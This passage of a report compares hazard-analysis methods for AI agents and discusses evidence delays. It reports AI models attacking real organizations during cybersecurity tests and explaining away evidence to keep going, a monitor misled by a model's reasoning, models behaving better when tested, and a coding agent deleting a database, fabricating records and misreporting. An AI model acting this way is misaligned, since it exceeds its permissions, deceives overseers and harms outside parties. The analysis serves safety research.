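Aviv and colleagues also ranked their 48 threats with OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The system takes a standard severity score for software vulnerabilities, from 0 to 10. It then rates ten features of the agent's part in the attack, such as autonomy, memory and use of tools, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each and adds them up. The final score is

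(standard severity + agent features)/2 × 0.97

The 0.97 is a small discount, because researchers have demonstrated the attacks but nobody has seen them in real deployments. (A further factor, for existing safeguards, was 1 throughout.) For an attack that feeds the agent misleading information before it draws up a mandate, the two parts were 8.3 and 6.5:

(8.3 + 6.5)/2 × 0.97 = 7.2

Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as High, so this threat was one of eight to reach that band.

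Aviv and colleagues justify averaging the two parts on the grounds that both run from 0 to 10, so the result does too, and both get equal weight. This makes the score convenient, but it isn't evidence that a threat scoring 7.2 is more dangerous than one scoring 6.3. Taking the higher of the two parts, or any other weighted average, would also keep the result between 0 and 10.

The ratings depend on how the standard severity and the agent score are weighted. A second threat, in which an agent reuses a mandate meant for one purchase, has a standard severity of 8.9 and an agent score of 4.0, which gives a combined score of 6.3, or Medium. If the standard severity counted twice as much as the agent score, the first threat would score 7.5 and the second 7.0, and both would be High.

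Averaging also lowers the score whenever the agent features sum to less than the standard severity, which users may not expect because the features are meant to amplify a vulnerability. The reused mandate drops from 8.9 to 6.3, and a flaw with the maximum severity of 10 and no agent features would get 4.9.

AIVSS is still changing. Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5, and Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. In the newer document, OWASP describes technical severity as a baseline to which agent capabilities add, which doesn't fit an average. Version 0.8 still turns ranked categories (none, partial and full) into numbers for an equation, so it is open to the same objection as FMEA's risk priority numbers. Its list of ten features drops goal-driven planning and adds reliance on natural language. These are reasonable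 editorial decisions, but if the system were based on data about real attacks, OWASP would have had to use that data to justify them.

To test whether the scores are repeatable, Aviv and colleagues had eight people each apply the same rules to 15 threats. Of the 120 ratings, 111 (92.5 per cent) fell in the same severity band as the original score. This is far better agreement than the hospital teams achieved with FMEA. It means that people can follow the instructions consistently, but it doesn't show that the formula is right.

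Aviv and colleagues also carried out attacks for all eight High threats on a test system they had built, since no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. These demonstrations are good evidence that the eight threats are real weaknesses of such a system. But without similar attempts on a sample of the lower-scoring threats, they can't show whether the scores separate dangerous threats from minor ones. Somebody would have to record which threats attackers later exploit and how much the damage costs, then compare that with the scores. Until then, a team can use AIVSS to make its reasoning explicit, but should not drop a threat because it scored 6.7.

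### Model evaluations

Model evaluations are also a new method, and AI developers rely on them more than on any hazard analysis. One large advantage is that developers can observe the agent's behaviour. If the invoicing company's agent obeys the hidden instructions in 6 of 200 bug reports, the company knows that this version of the agent, with these tools and instructions, fails on about 3 per cent of such reports. A HAZOP does not produce a failure rate like this. The company can then change the agent's instructions and repeat the test to see whether the rate falls.

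The figure applies to the behavior the company tested, on tasks like the ones it used. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, and a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do. Either can be accurate and still provide little evidence of how the agent will behave in actual use, where tasks are longer and its actions have real consequences. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, so a good result can overstate its safety.

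An average success rate can also hide failures on the riskiest tasks. Boston and colleagues give the example of a system with 87 per cent average accuracy that does well on routine tasks but fails unpredictably on complex ones, where most of the risk lies. If the invoicing agent handles 900 simple changes with 99 per cent success and 100 difficult ones with 60 per cent, its average success rate is 95.1 per cent, even though four in ten difficult changes go wrong.

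An evaluation may also be unable to detect what it is looking for. Boston and colleagues planted errors in some of their accounting documents to see whether their monitors would detect them. The results for those documents looked the same as for clean ones, because defects in the system hid any difference. Without the planted errors, someone might have taken the lack of a signal for good news. The company could likewise include a few known harmful changes in its test set. If the evaluation doesn't flag them, its clean results on the other changes mean very little.

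Some hazards hardly show up in behavior. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner in which one part reads the code and settings, another compares the specifications that different components use, and a third attacks a running copy of the system. They tried it on 18 cases of known threats in their test system. On average, the attacks alone found about 3 of the 18, reading the code found 10, and all three parts together found 14. The comparison understates a little what attacks can find, because the scanner had no attack ready for some of the threats. But only the attacks revealed that an agent could call tools before the user had consented.

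Evaluations of the model also don't cover the people around it. Carlucci and colleagues note that no such test would have revealed the missing responsibilities in the safety frameworks. Even if an agent refused 199 of 200 hidden instructions, the company would still need to know who gets the alert about the one it didn't refuse, and whether that person is available.

### Demonstrations by people who favor the method

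Most other first applications come from advocates of the method used. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) state that STRIDE is inadequate for agents and then apply MAESTRO to their own network-monitoring agent. They confirmed that an attacker can overload the agent with replayed traffic and can alter a log that the agent uses as its memory. STRIDE has categories for both attacks, denial of service and tampering. The experiment shows that MAESTRO can help find real weaknesses, but it gives no reason to think that STRIDE would have missed these.

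Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, took the opposite approach and redefined STRIDE's six threats for AI systems. They attacked a test chatbot with 50 hostile prompts, three times each, and the success rate fell from 80 per cent to 15 per cent after they added safeguards. (The figures seem to be rounded, since 85 per cent of the 30 attempts in one category is not a whole number.) The drop is evidence that the safeguards work against such prompts. It would be evidence for STRIDE-AI only if another method would have led to worse safeguards, and prompt injection, the weakness they tested, was already on OWASP's public list. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that they have a single case and that the risk scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement.

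In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) added a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to agents. They also trained AI models to find threats in system diagrams, using about 1,200 automatically generated examples. A model that reproduces the labels in these examples perfectly could still miss threats that real systems face, because the labels may omit them.

The STPA applications have similar limits. Barrett and colleagues turned STPA into AI-related prompts for analysts and demonstrated them on one example, an intelligence agency that uses agents to monitor chats. They left for later work systems with several agents, systems that modify themselves and systems with no single controller, which are the cases where the mismatch argument is strongest. Doshi and colleagues went further. They used steps adapted from STPA to derive rules about what a calendar agent may send to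 whom, then checked the rules in a formal model, a mathematical description of the system that a program can search for violations. The program quickly found leaks without the rules and found none with them. This is strong evidence that the rules would prevent the leak if the real system labelled private information correctly, but Doshi and colleagues already had the leak in mind when they chose the example.

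A demonstration by a method's supporters can show that people can apply the method to an agent, and it can produce hazards that other engineers can check for themselves. One real hazard refutes the claim that the method is useless for agents. But a demonstration does not show what share of hazards the method misses, because the demonstrators choose the system, often know its weaknesses beforehand, and can stop once they have a few good examples. They may also never publish if the method finds nothing interesting. Carlucci and colleagues are unusual in reporting two FRAM scenarios that they discarded, one because it was unrealistic and one because it was only ordinary software quality management.

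Results that go against the interests of the people reporting them deserve more weight. Aviv and colleagues had built their catalogue with MAESTRO, so they had good reason to hope that STRIDE would do badly. Their finding that STRIDE covered two thirds of the threats is therefore more convincing than another success for MAESTRO would have been.

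## Incidents with deployed agents and the delay before evidence arrives

Demonstrations on test systems can reveal possible failures of an agent. Evidence of actual failures comes from incidents, and it arrives slowly. After harm occurs, someone has to notice, report and study it, and other experts have to agree on what it means. Each step adds to the evidence lag, the time between a new kind of system coming into use and sound evidence becoming available about its hazards or about methods for finding them.

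Several cases from 2026 have published dates for most of the stages. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their agents could break into computers. The agents were supposed to attack assigned targets in a closed environment, but some reached the internet and broke into the systems of real organizations. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines that attack. Anthropic described its cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and in a longer assessment in September 2026.

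| Stage | OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three cases | Anthropic's fourth case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | July | April at the earliest | January |
| Developer notices | By 21 July | 24 July | August |
| Developer tells the public | 21 July | 30 July | September |
| Fuller study appears | 26 August | September | Only a preliminary one by September |

In Anthropic's cases, the longest delay came before anyone noticed. The company began to search its records only after OpenAI's announcement, and found the first three cases by the next day. It reached two of the three harmed organizations, and neither had detected the break-in. The first search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, overlooked a set of transcripts, so Anthropic didn't find the January case until August, when it was assembling records for outside investigators. It then searched about 481 million transcripts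 and found no other case as serious.

Few companies that use agents keep such records, and some don't know they have agents. When OWASP (2025) released a list of the top ten risks for agents, one of its leaders, Keren Katz, warned that companies often face attacks without realizing that agents are running on their systems.

Laws can shorten the reporting stage. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* lists deadlines from four hours, under European rules for financial firms, to 15 days, under a Californian law on advanced AI. Anthropic published its first three cases six days after finding them. But reporting deadlines don't help when nobody has noticed the incident, and the January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

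Public records can hide the delay. The AI Incident Database gives 30 July 2026 as the date of an incident in which the Anthropic model Claude Mythos 5 broke into outside systems, but that is the day Anthropic announced it. A researcher who used that date to measure the time from harm to disclosure would get zero days.

Further study can also change the conclusions drawn from an incident. In July, Anthropic thought its cases were closer to an operational failure than to misbehavior by the models, which had been told they were in a simulation. It was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped attacking once it recognized the target was real. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models tended to explain away strong evidence that they were on the real internet. It had also rerun the newest model from points along the same transcript, and the model continued its attack in most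 reruns. A company that drew lessons from these incidents in early August would have checked its network settings but worried too little about the model.

Independent study takes longer still. According to The Decoder, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, expects a full investigation of such an incident to take weeks or months. Wijk and Cotra, who work for METR, and Greenblatt planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because they went back twice to clear up questions and get more complete data. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, which left out a later break-in to its own systems. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They also write that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, which affected some of their wording and redactions, but they stand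 by their conclusions.

Agreement can take months even when the facts are available. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as they stood on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This disagreement became public nearly four months after 15 July, and experts who want to write an agreed conclusion into a standard need longer.

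### Evidence about models that developers have replaced

Anthropic's January case involved an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6. By the time the company described the case in September, it had released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A delay of eight months would matter little for a chemical plant that runs for thirty years.

Faster work only partly solves the problem. METR (2026) recorded its observations of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 23 September, and judged it substantially better than an earlier model at tasks whose results can be checked. METR published the observations less than seven weeks later, on 9 November, but by then it was already directing readers to a newer assessment based on much more of Anthropic's internal information.

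Careful experiments take longer than seven weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is much better evidence than an expert's opinion or a model's exam score, because the researchers assigned the help at random and observed what people could do. But the models dated from mid-2025, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, developers had released more capable ones.

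That same month, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second *International AI Safety Report*, which over a hundred experts helped to prepare. They estimated that coding agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a programmer half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. This gives an idea of how much models can change while researchers recruit volunteers, run a trial and write it up, though coding is not laboratory work and a repeat of the trial might not turn out differently.

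A negative result of this kind goes out of date sooner than a positive one. If the 2025 models had clearly helped the novices, their more capable successors would probably help too, unless developers had added better safeguards. But the 2025 models made no clear difference, so the trial doesn't show whether newer ones would. It is still a useful baseline, and researchers who keep the tasks and procedure ready can repeat it sooner.

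Evidence about safety analysis methods should stay valid longer than evidence about models. Suppose researchers spend a year on blind tests and find that FMEA teams rarely consider that an agent might delete a failing test. By the time the results appear, the agents will have changed, but the FMEA procedure and the people who use it will not. The teams' coverage could still get worse if new agents bring more of the kinds of hazards that FMEA misses, so estimates of coverage would need regular updating.

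### From plausible threats to recorded incidents

Evidence about agents is catching up despite these delays. Help Net Security compares the first two editions of OWASP's regular report on agent security. The 2025 edition listed plausible threats. The June 2026 edition, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, links nearly every category of risk to known software flaws, vendors' warnings or reports of break-ins.

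Some of these incidents closely resemble the invoicing company's worries. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing, made up thousands of records, and falsely reported that nobody could undo the deletion. There was no attacker. The danger that an agent with the password to the customer database could delete it is therefore no longer hypothetical, and the company doesn't need a new method to find it. Coding agents make up 28 of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracks, so the company can expect more incidents to learn from.

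Another case shows how an attacker can exploit a track record. Somebody published a tool that connects agents to an email service, and released fifteen harmless versions before adding a line of code that secretly sent data elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for past successes, (n + 1)/(n + 2), would have given the sixteenth version a 16/17 chance of being harmless, or about 94 per cent. The formula treats the versions as draws from the same pool, but the attacker had released the harmless ones to build trust.

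The incidents in the 2026 edition are good evidence that OWASP's categories describe real threats, but weaker evidence that the categories are complete. A test of completeness would start from the incidents and count how many fit no category. Broad categories would pass even that test easily, because nearly any incident can go under a heading such as "tool misuse". The experts behind the December 2025 list had already seen real incidents, so the list was only partly a prediction.

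In August 2026, OWASP compared expert opinion with incidents more directly. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the risks of software built on large language models (LLMs), and earlier editions had relied on the judgement of practitioners. OWASP (2026) describes the new edition as grounded in thousands of real incidents. ReversingLabs, a security company that interviewed the list's founder, Steve Wilson, for its blog, reports that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Of these, 6,639 (86 per cent) had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Wilson said this was the first time in three years of making the list that there had been enough data to use.

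The practitioner vote and the incident data ranked some important risks differently. Practitioners again voted the greatest risk to be prompt injection, in which text that a model reads changes its behavior. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that this risk would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had used only the incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that misinformation, meaning wrong output that people or other software act on, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. Misinformation rose only from ninth to seventh in the final ranking.

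The weights can therefore decide the order. Suppose, for illustration, that OWASP averaged ranks, and that prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh in the incidents, while misinformation came ninth and second. With the vote counting for three quarters, the averages are

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 and 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25

so prompt injection is far ahead. With equal weights the averages would be 6 and 5.5, and misinformation would come out ahead. OWASP gave the incidents a low weight because it didn't want one noisy year of data to overrule hundreds of practitioners. This is a sensible precaution, but the exact figure of a quarter is a judgement too.

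OWASP attributes the small number of prompt injection incidents in public databases to the effort teams put into preventing them. This may well be true, but people could say the same about any threat with few incidents, and the count alone can't show whether good defenses are holding off the threat or experts are overrating it. Comparing similar systems with and without the defenses would help. The invoicing company could do this by feeding hidden instructions to its agent in a sealed copy of its system, first with the safeguards on and then with them off.

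### What incident counts leave out

An incident database contains only the incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and some kinds of harm are much easier to notice than others. Suppose agents cause 1,000 leaks of customer data in a year. If people notice 80 per cent of the leaks and report half of those, the database gains 400 leaks. Suppose agents also put slightly wrong totals on 3,000 invoices. If people notice 20 per cent of these and report a tenth of those, the database gains 60 wrong invoices. Leaks then appear nearly seven times as common as wrong invoices in the database, although they are only a third as common.

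Many entries in vulnerability databases describe flaws that somebody found before they caused harm, so the number of entries depends on how many people were looking. Help Net Security reports 57 published security warnings for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, and 22 for the coding agent Claude Code. The n8n count may be higher because the tool has more users, more researchers examining it, or developers who are more willing to publish warnings, so the difference doesn't show that n8n is more dangerous.

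We can learn even less about safety analysis methods from incident counts. A database might contain 30 incidents at companies that used STRIDE and 3 at companies that used MAESTRO. If 1,000 companies used STRIDE and 50 used MAESTRO, the rates are 3 per cent and 6 per cent, so MAESTRO has twice the rate despite having a tenth of the incidents. Even these rates would not show which method is better, because companies with the riskiest agents may be more likely to choose MAESTRO. The database also has no record of accidents that companies prevented by removing hazards they found with a HAZOP.

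An investigator can learn about a method from an incident only with the hazard list that the developers drew up beforehand. The invoicing company could date its list and keep it unchanged. If the agent later did harm, anyone could check the list to see whether the company had missed the hazard or had found it and done nothing.

### A familiar fault and a new behavior

Anthropic's four cases combined an old kind of fault, a misconfigured network connection, with a new kind of behavior. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but an outside company had built the test environment, and neither company knew that its machines were connected to the internet.

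The models' use of the connection was new. They interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them carry on, which Anthropic calls "biased reasoning", and kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm, which it calls "recklessness". One model concluded that a real company must be part of the exercise because it had the same name as the invented target. When Anthropic simulated the situation in 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of them, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for two newer models. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the behavior.

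Fixing the connection would not have corrected the model's behavior. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took a series of unauthorized actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

With hindsight, a team using FMEA would easily have listed the open connection. The barrier between the test machines and the internet is a part that can fail by letting traffic through, and nobody would notice for some time. Filling in the effect column would have been harder. An ordinary test program would usually do nothing with an accidental internet connection, so the team might have rated the failure's severity 2 out of 10. To rate it 9, they would have had to know how the agent was likely to behave.

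A fault tree makes the same dependence explicit. Write N for an open network connection and B for an agent that attacks real systems it can reach. The top event, an attack on an outside organization, is then

T = N × B

An analyst who thought B was nearly impossible would have seen little reason to spend money on N. The tree has a place for the new behavior, but the method doesn't provide an estimate of how likely it is.

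In a HAZOP, applying the guide word "no" to "target that the agent can reach" could have prompted the team to ask what the agent would do if the exercise had no solution within its limits. Anthropic writes that it had never tested a security exercise that both lacked such a solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real.

STPA probably brings the two halves together most naturally. The agent is a controller, and a command to attack a machine is unsafe when the machine is real. The analyst looks for reasons the agent might give that command anyway, and an obvious one is that it has been told everything is simulated. But an analyst could easily have stopped there and recommended better information for the agent, even though Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of correct information and explained it away.

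STRIDE and MAESTRO start from attackers, but nobody had hijacked these agents. A MAESTRO team would still have checked the network settings as part of the infrastructure layer, and its ten-phase version also lists runaway agents. STRIDE analysts who diagrammed only the test environment would have omitted the outside organizations.

This analysis relies on hindsight. Anyone who knows the outcome can find a row, a branch or a guide word that fits it, so it would take blind tests to learn whether analysts would have found these hazards beforehand. Anthropic's model evaluations before the incidents did not reveal behavior this severe, although the company had reported milder forms of it in earlier models.

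Anthropic also checked whether its monitors, programs that watch for dangerous actions, would have caught the first three cases. One existing monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Given the actions without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Newer monitors catch the behavior reliably, but Anthropic built them after learning of such cases, so their success is weaker evidence than success in a blind test would be.

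In its August report, Anthropic judged that misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, posed a low risk of catastrophe. Outside reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with this as a best guess, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

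This doubt greatly affects how strongly a reassuring report supports the conclusion that risk is low. Suppose the methods would report "low risk" 95 per cent of the time if the risk were low, and 80 per cent of the time if it were high. That verdict would multiply the odds of low risk by only 95/80, or about 1.19. If the methods would miss a high risk only 10 per cent of the time, the same verdict would multiply the odds by 9.5. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

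### Whether to wait for better evidence

Governments face a choice like the invoicing company's, but with much more at stake. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks arrives. Policymakers may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Bommasani and sixteen colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill that year on similar grounds, saying that regulation should rest on empirical evidence.

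OWASP's figures give this position some support. Practitioners had ranked misinformation near the bottom of their list, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. If a government had turned the practitioners' ranking into law, companies might have spent years on the wrong priorities, because laws are harder to revise than OWASP's list. A law that required every developer to use one safety analysis method would carry the same risk, because nobody yet knows how well any method covers agents.

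Casper and colleagues reply that waiting can prevent the evidence from being gathered. Companies decide what to disclose, and they have little reason to publish embarrassing details. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Harms that are hard to measure get less study, and an unprecedented disaster produces no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before it was lost in 1986, but nine successes alone can't rule out a failure rate as high as 28 per cent.

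They also compare recent calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, and point out that five of the seventeen authors on the 2024 article, counting Bommasani, had industry ties that it didn't disclose. Those ties are a good reason to read the article critically, but a demand for evidence can be reasonable even when some of the people making it would profit from delay.

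The two sides' proposals are more alike than one would expect from their dispute. Casper and colleagues want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, and list fifteen aims for them. Bommasani and colleagues also call for incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that their proposal gives regulators no particular role in either. The remaining question is whether governments should compel companies to collect and share evidence before anyone has proved that the risks are serious.

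On this narrower question, Anthropic's cases support Casper and colleagues. Anthropic had the evidence of the January break-in in its own files for about seven months, and started searching only because a competitor had announced an incident. A duty to keep such records and search them regularly might have revealed the break-in while Opus 4.6 was still new. This duty would burden companies, especially small ones, but a government could impose it without deciding whether developers should use FMEA, STPA or MAESTRO.

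## How practitioners and standards committees choose methods

Few people wait for blind tests or incident data before choosing a safety analysis method. Practitioners may instead use the method they learned in training, the one a client asked for, or the one in their industry's standard. These can be sensible reasons, but they can also keep a weak method in use for decades.

### Reasons practitioners give

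For *Examining the Systemic Accident Analysis Research-Practice Gap*, Underwood (2013) interviewed 42 safety professionals in ten countries to learn why so few of them used systems methods, which look for the causes of an accident in interactions across a whole system. He asked about analyzing accidents after they happen. Most of the practitioners did not know STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, or the two other best-known systems methods. The table shows the percentage of each group that mentioned some of the main influences on their choice of method.

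| Influence | Accident investigators (9) | Health and safety professionals (17) | Human factors experts (10) | Researchers (6) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need to show who was accountable | 56 | 41 | 30 | 67 | 45 |
| Methods not designed for practitioners | 33 | 24 | 80 | 50 | 43 |
| Need for evidence that a method works | 11 | 35 | 60 | 50 | 38 |
| Earlier experience and training | 67 | 18 | 30 | 50 | 36 |
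| Time the analysis takes | 44 | 6 | 40 | 33 | 26 |
| Company policy | 22 | 18 | 50 | 17 | 26 |

Accountability came up most often. Some clients want an investigation to help them in court, and a method that traces an accident to a dozen decisions doesn't give them an obvious culprit. This probably matters less to a team looking for hazards before anything has gone wrong, such as the one at the invoicing company.

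Training affects which methods people choose both before and after an accident. Six of the nine accident investigators said that experience and training affected their approach, while only one raised the need for evidence. Consultants told Underwood that they needed a method with a track record to be credible with clients. But one health and safety professional said that "validity comes very much down the line," after speed and whether other people understand the technique.

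Underwood recruited whoever was available, so his percentages are weak evidence about the profession as a whole. The interviews are more useful because they show how the reasons reinforce each other. Practitioners want to see that a systems method works in industry, but nobody can show this until somebody in industry uses it. Some accident databases have categories only for simple chains of cause and effect, so records in the older format keep accumulating. One practitioner who collected broader data had to convert it to fit. New research may not change many minds either, because only 23 per cent of the practitioners named research literature as a source of new knowledge, while 51 per cent named colleagues and other contacts.

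Managers also influence the choice, leading some experts to produce figures they don't fully trust. Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021), in *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods*, interviewed 11 safety experts and held focus groups with another 18. Practitioners said they felt pressure to put a number on human error because managers "want hard numbers". Yet seven of the practitioners and safety managers saw problems with such numbers, and two interviewees said an analyst could manipulate the calculation to get any result.

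Farooqi and colleagues also asked about FRAM, the method based on normal variation in everyday work. Thirteen of the 29 experts saw value in its approach, and eight called it time-consuming and complex. Five of those eight had used it or already knew it, so the complaint didn't come only from newcomers. In a railway exercise, three of the five newcomers had trouble finding the combinations of small variations that FRAM is meant to reveal.

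The largest of these studies is an online survey from the summer of 2017, reported in *System Safety Practice* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2019). Of the 124 practitioners who responded, 90 were familiar with FMEA or a close relative, 78 with fault trees, and 59 with HAZOP or similar methods. Only 16 knew STPA or another method based on STAMP, and four knew a method for security threats, such as STRIDE. The respondents were volunteers, many of them from online groups, so the exact figures mean little, but a different sample would probably still have shown that more practitioners knew FMEA than STPA.

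These practitioners had doubts about their methods long before companies gave agents write access. They rated the methods and standards available for seven kinds of modern system, and AI was the only one with a median answer of "not adequate". However, they were divided on whether FMEA and fault trees had become too difficult to apply to complex new technology. When making safety decisions, they most valued expert opinion, experience from earlier projects and accident reports, all of which are scarce for a team with its first agent.

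For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees heard an explanation of about five minutes for each method, with a car tire as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then gave their first impressions. They thought both methods would give their work a useful structure, but they expected resistance because companies reward product teams for launching products and a risk assessment can delay a launch. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person.

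Three years later, Hong, Timperley and Kästner found in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) that developers of machine learning products still rarely used either method, mainly because of the time and expertise required. They proposed having a language model do much of the work, and tried this with STPA on an app that recommends hiking trails. The model helped them list 20 groups of people with a stake in the app, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. The analysis of the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

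A language model can therefore do much of the writing, but people still have to decide which entries matter. Hong and colleagues merged the 1,159 hazards into 50 and worked out countermeasures for three of them. One of the three was that the app doesn't personalize its recommendations well, which few safety engineers would call a hazard. A team with little training might find it harder to pick the dangerous entries out of such a list than to write a short list of its own.

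### Conservatism bias

Conservatism bias means giving an established method more weight than its evidence warrants just because it is established. It is hard to distinguish from justified caution, because a cautious committee and a biased one will both keep the old method. One test is whether the committee would demand the same evidence of the old method as it does of new ones if somebody proposed the old method today.

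Suppose a hospital committee refuses to adopt STPA until two teams have used it on the same process and found mostly the same hazards. FMEA would fail the same test, since the two British hospital teams had only 34 per cent of their entries in common. If the committee keeps FMEA anyway, it must have another reason, which may be a good one. Staff know FMEA, inspectors can read the results, and training 500 people for two days would take 1,000 working days. The committee can openly weigh these practical reasons against the additional hazards STPA might find, but it is biased if it treats the effort of switching as evidence that FMEA finds more hazards.

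One of Underwood's interviewees, a human factors expert, described a similar double standard for AcciMaps, which are diagrams of how decisions at different levels of a system, from regulators to front-line staff, contributed to an accident. The expert said that anyone who used one to argue that a system was safe would "get laughed out of the room" because the method is so subjective. But three of the experts whom Farooqi and colleagues interviewed said that the results of FMEA and HAZOP also depend on who takes part. AcciMaps may still be more subjective, but a reviewer would need repeatability figures for both kinds of method to know.

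The machine learning practitioners are a less clear case. Many of them already knew something like FMEA, and they were interested in exploring STPA only if they saw concrete evidence of its benefits. They also expected STPA to need more training and more coordination between teams. It is reasonable to want more evidence for a method that takes more work, even if this looks like a double standard.

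Caution is also reasonable when nobody knows how well a new method performs. If the old method finds about 60 of every 100 hazards and the new one might find 80 or only 40, a committee can sensibly keep the old one and try the new one alongside it. Caution is not a good explanation for refusing even a small trial.

### Why standards change slowly

A standard can make one committee's preference common practice across an industry. Standards change slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the merits of the methods.

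Consensus voting can make it hard for a standards committee to require a new method. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC approve a standard only if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 20 countries vote and 14 support a draft, the other six can still block it by voting against it. When members disagree about a new method, the easiest compromise is to leave it out or add it to a list of options.

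Standards are also revised infrequently. IEC published the first parts of IEC 61508, its general standard for electronic safety systems, in 1998 and the second edition in 2010. Anthropic released three new Opus models between January and September 2026. People who follow a standard may not want it revised more often. A health and safety professional told Underwood that the owners of a licensed nuclear plant never want to change the plant because they have spent so much on getting it licensed.

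Following a standard also offers some legal protection. After an accident, a company that used the usual method can say it did what competent companies do, while one that used an unusual method has to defend its choice. Rismani and colleagues interviewed a program manager who described teams that have to decide by themselves what is fair enough and worry, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" Following a standard eases part of that worry, whether or not its method finds more hazards.

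Regulators want to compare one company's analysis with another's, which is easier if everyone uses the same method. The American nuclear regulator's staff had no criteria for judging a finished STPA and would have had less trouble with a familiar kind of document. Comparability is useful because a reviewer who has read 200 fault trees can spot a weak one, but it also favors whichever method came first.

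IEC 61508 puts the burden of proof on developers who depart from its recommendations. It rates software techniques separately for each of four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique, or use one that the standard advises against, have to explain why and get the assessor's agreement. Developers who follow the recommendations don't have to show that the techniques work, although Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence for such techniques. The standard's rule for systems "proven in use" is much stricter than any requirement for recommending a technique.

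### STPA's path into the car industry

Leveson published STAMP in 2004, and it was still little known when Underwood did his interviews and when the 2017 survey was done. By November 2025, STPA was one of 15 methods in VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a volume of recommendations from the German car industry's association.

VDA had practical reasons to look beyond FMEA. It says that engineers still typically analyze software risks with methods designed for hardware, and that the latest version of FMEA has limitations for such risks. It adds that rules from an international body of carmakers and their associations further restrict the choice of methods, and that in practice the existing analyses often took too much time and overlooked risks.

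In its entry on STPA, VDA recommends the method especially for complex control software, because it can reveal unsafe commands even when nobody knows their root cause. VDA also warns that the documentation takes much longer than with classical methods, and that anyone who wants a risk priority number has to add an FMEA. Given the problems with multiplying the scores behind that number, an engineer may be better off without it. The five works listed at the end of the entry are guides to STPA or applications of it, and none compares how many hazards different methods find.

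Growing dissatisfaction with FMEA probably helped STPA more than new evidence did. VDA does not seem to have waited 21 years for a decisive experiment. The Stuttgart comparison of STPA with FMEA and fault trees had been available for ten years, and VDA doesn't cite it in the entry. The preface refers instead to an "urgent need" to address software risks and to a volume produced in a short time.

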